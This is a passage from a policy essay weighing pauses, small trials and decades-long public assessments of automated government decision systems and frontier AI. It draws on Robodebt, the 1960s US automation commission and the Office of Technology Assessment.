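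A government can order its own departments to pause automated decisions without a treaty, but the order may be hard to enforce. The software may run on an ordinary office computer, and officials may disagree about what counts. If a ban covers systems that make decisions, a department can say that its program only gives advice. A department can also get around a rule by buying the results from someone else. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had for two years received automatic alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, despite the city's restrictions. A pause would need a definition based on what happens in practice, such as how often officials depart from the program's answer, and someone outside the department to check.

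Critics also suspect that a pause would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit leading companies and hold back newer ones. He argued that companies worried about their own models were free to slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In November Anthropic did delay training a new model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a narrow gap also suggests that one company can do little alone.

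Sacks may be right about the motive but wrong about the risk. Either way, a pause could help incumbents, including in public services. A freeze on new systems would leave an agency with its old one, even one as bad as Robodebt, and would protect that system's supplier from better competitors. A government can avoid this by making existing systems pass the same assessment as new ones.

### Learning only from use

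Some effects appear only when people use a system. A laboratory test could not have shown how the Polish doctors would work unaided after months with AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* similarly argues that waiting preserves a company's flexibility but builds no internal capability. A government that pauses every system may resume knowing no more about these effects and with less experience.

Bachelet answered that this kind of learning harms people's rights. "We cannot afford to continue playing catch-up regarding AI," she said, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*. She objected to letting organisations use AI with few limits and dealing with the consequences afterwards.

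A small trial is a compromise between deploying the system and waiting. In the example above, the government could irreversibly deploy the system to 5 per cent of people and use the result to decide about everyone else. If the trial reveals the outcome, this plan is worth (0.05 × 28) + (0.95 × 63), or about 61, almost as much as waiting when waiting reveals the outcome. If the trial reveals nothing, the plan is worth 18.5. A trial is therefore the best choice when using the system reveals the outcome, waiting alone doesn't, and the system is hard to withdraw.

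Trials provide the least evidence about the effects that most worry advocates of a long assessment. An office that automates 5 per cent of its claims will see no loss of skill, because it still has plenty of practised officials. It also can't observe feedback between many systems.

### What six months could reveal

In six months, 20 reviewers who each handle 36 files a day could properly re-examine 90,000 past decisions. That is fewer than the program in the earlier examples produced in a day, but it is enough to estimate the error rate closely. If 2 per cent of decisions were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, provided the reviewers recognised the mistakes. They would probably also find a few cases of a fault that affected only one decision in 10,000.

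If the agency switched the program off, managers would learn how many claims their staff could still decide unaided, which other departments relied on the program's output, and whether the agency could end its contract. They could also test officials' skills and record the results as a baseline. A six-month pause in training frontier AI models would similarly give researchers time to study existing models.

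However, the pause could not show how automation affects people over a career, because nobody would be using the automation. Even with the program running, six months would be too short. Suppose officials spot 80 per cent of planted mistakes, and working with the program lowers this by one percentage point a year. Researchers test 1,000 officials who use the program and 1,000 who don't, giving each official one planted mistake. Chance could easily produce a gap of three points between the groups, so the researchers could not detect the real gap of half a point after six months. After ten years, the gap would be ten points and easy to detect.

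### An assessment over decades

A government that wants to know the effects of automated systems over decades has to keep measuring while some people use them and others don't. It would need to choose some offices at random and have officials there keep deciding cases themselves. People served by those offices might wait longer or get worse decisions, and the government would have to justify that to them. But without those offices, it could not separate the effects of automation from the effects of everything else that changed over twenty years.

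Most of what such an assessment should measure follows from the ways automated decisions go wrong:

| Measure | Method | When the results become useful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, including those nobody appeals | Re-examine random files using the original documents | Within weeks |
| Overlap between agencies' mistakes | Put the same test cases through each agency's system | Within months, then after each major update |
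| Detection delay | Record when each fault began and when somebody recognised it | After several years |
| Officials' unaided skill | Give them cases each year without the program's answer | After five to twenty years |
| A profession's ability to renew itself | Count newcomers who can decide cases and veterans who can teach them | After about a generation |
| Cost of withdrawal | Switch the program off in one office for a week | At once, then every year |

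The United States has tried two forms of public assessment. In 1964, amid fears that automation would cause mass unemployment, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members came from business, trade unions, universities and civil rights work, and Congress asked them to look ten years ahead. They reported in February 1966 that technology would destroy particular jobs, but that overall unemployment depended mainly on demand for goods and services. They expected that demand could keep up with technical change over the next decade.

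The commission also recommended that the government develop a system of social accounts, which would record innovation's harm to people alongside its economic gains. A long assessment of automated decisions would require something similar. But the commission was temporary and its work ended with the report, so it could not follow the same workers for ten years or check where its forecast had been wrong.

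The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, lasted longer. It had a permanent staff and a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1986 it published a study of federal record systems that covered computer matching, in which agencies compare sets of records to find people who may be receiving benefits wrongly. Two years later Congress passed a law requiring agencies to verify such a match independently and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting a benefit. Australia had no such safeguard in practice when it began matching tax records with benefit claims under Robodebt. American agencies kept matching records while the office studied the practice, so a useful assessment does not always need a pause.

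Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. A body meant to measure effects over thirty years has to survive many changes of government, including governments that dislike its results. Long-term funding set by law would help, although a later legislature could still repeal it. The body should also publish its data and methods so somebody else could continue the measurements if it closed.

Independence is already a problem for newer institutions. In November 2026 staff at the American government's centre for AI safety, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House has refused to slow AI, so it has an interest in what the centre finds, as do AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that leading AI companies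 had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. But an auditor may be reluctant to criticise the client that pays it. Mowshowitz says that the evaluators inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised.

For public services, a national audit office would be a reasonable choice to carry out the assessment, because it usually reports to parliament and already has the right to inspect departments' records. It would need staff who could decide a benefit claim or read a scan themselves, and it would have to keep training them after the departments had stopped training their own.
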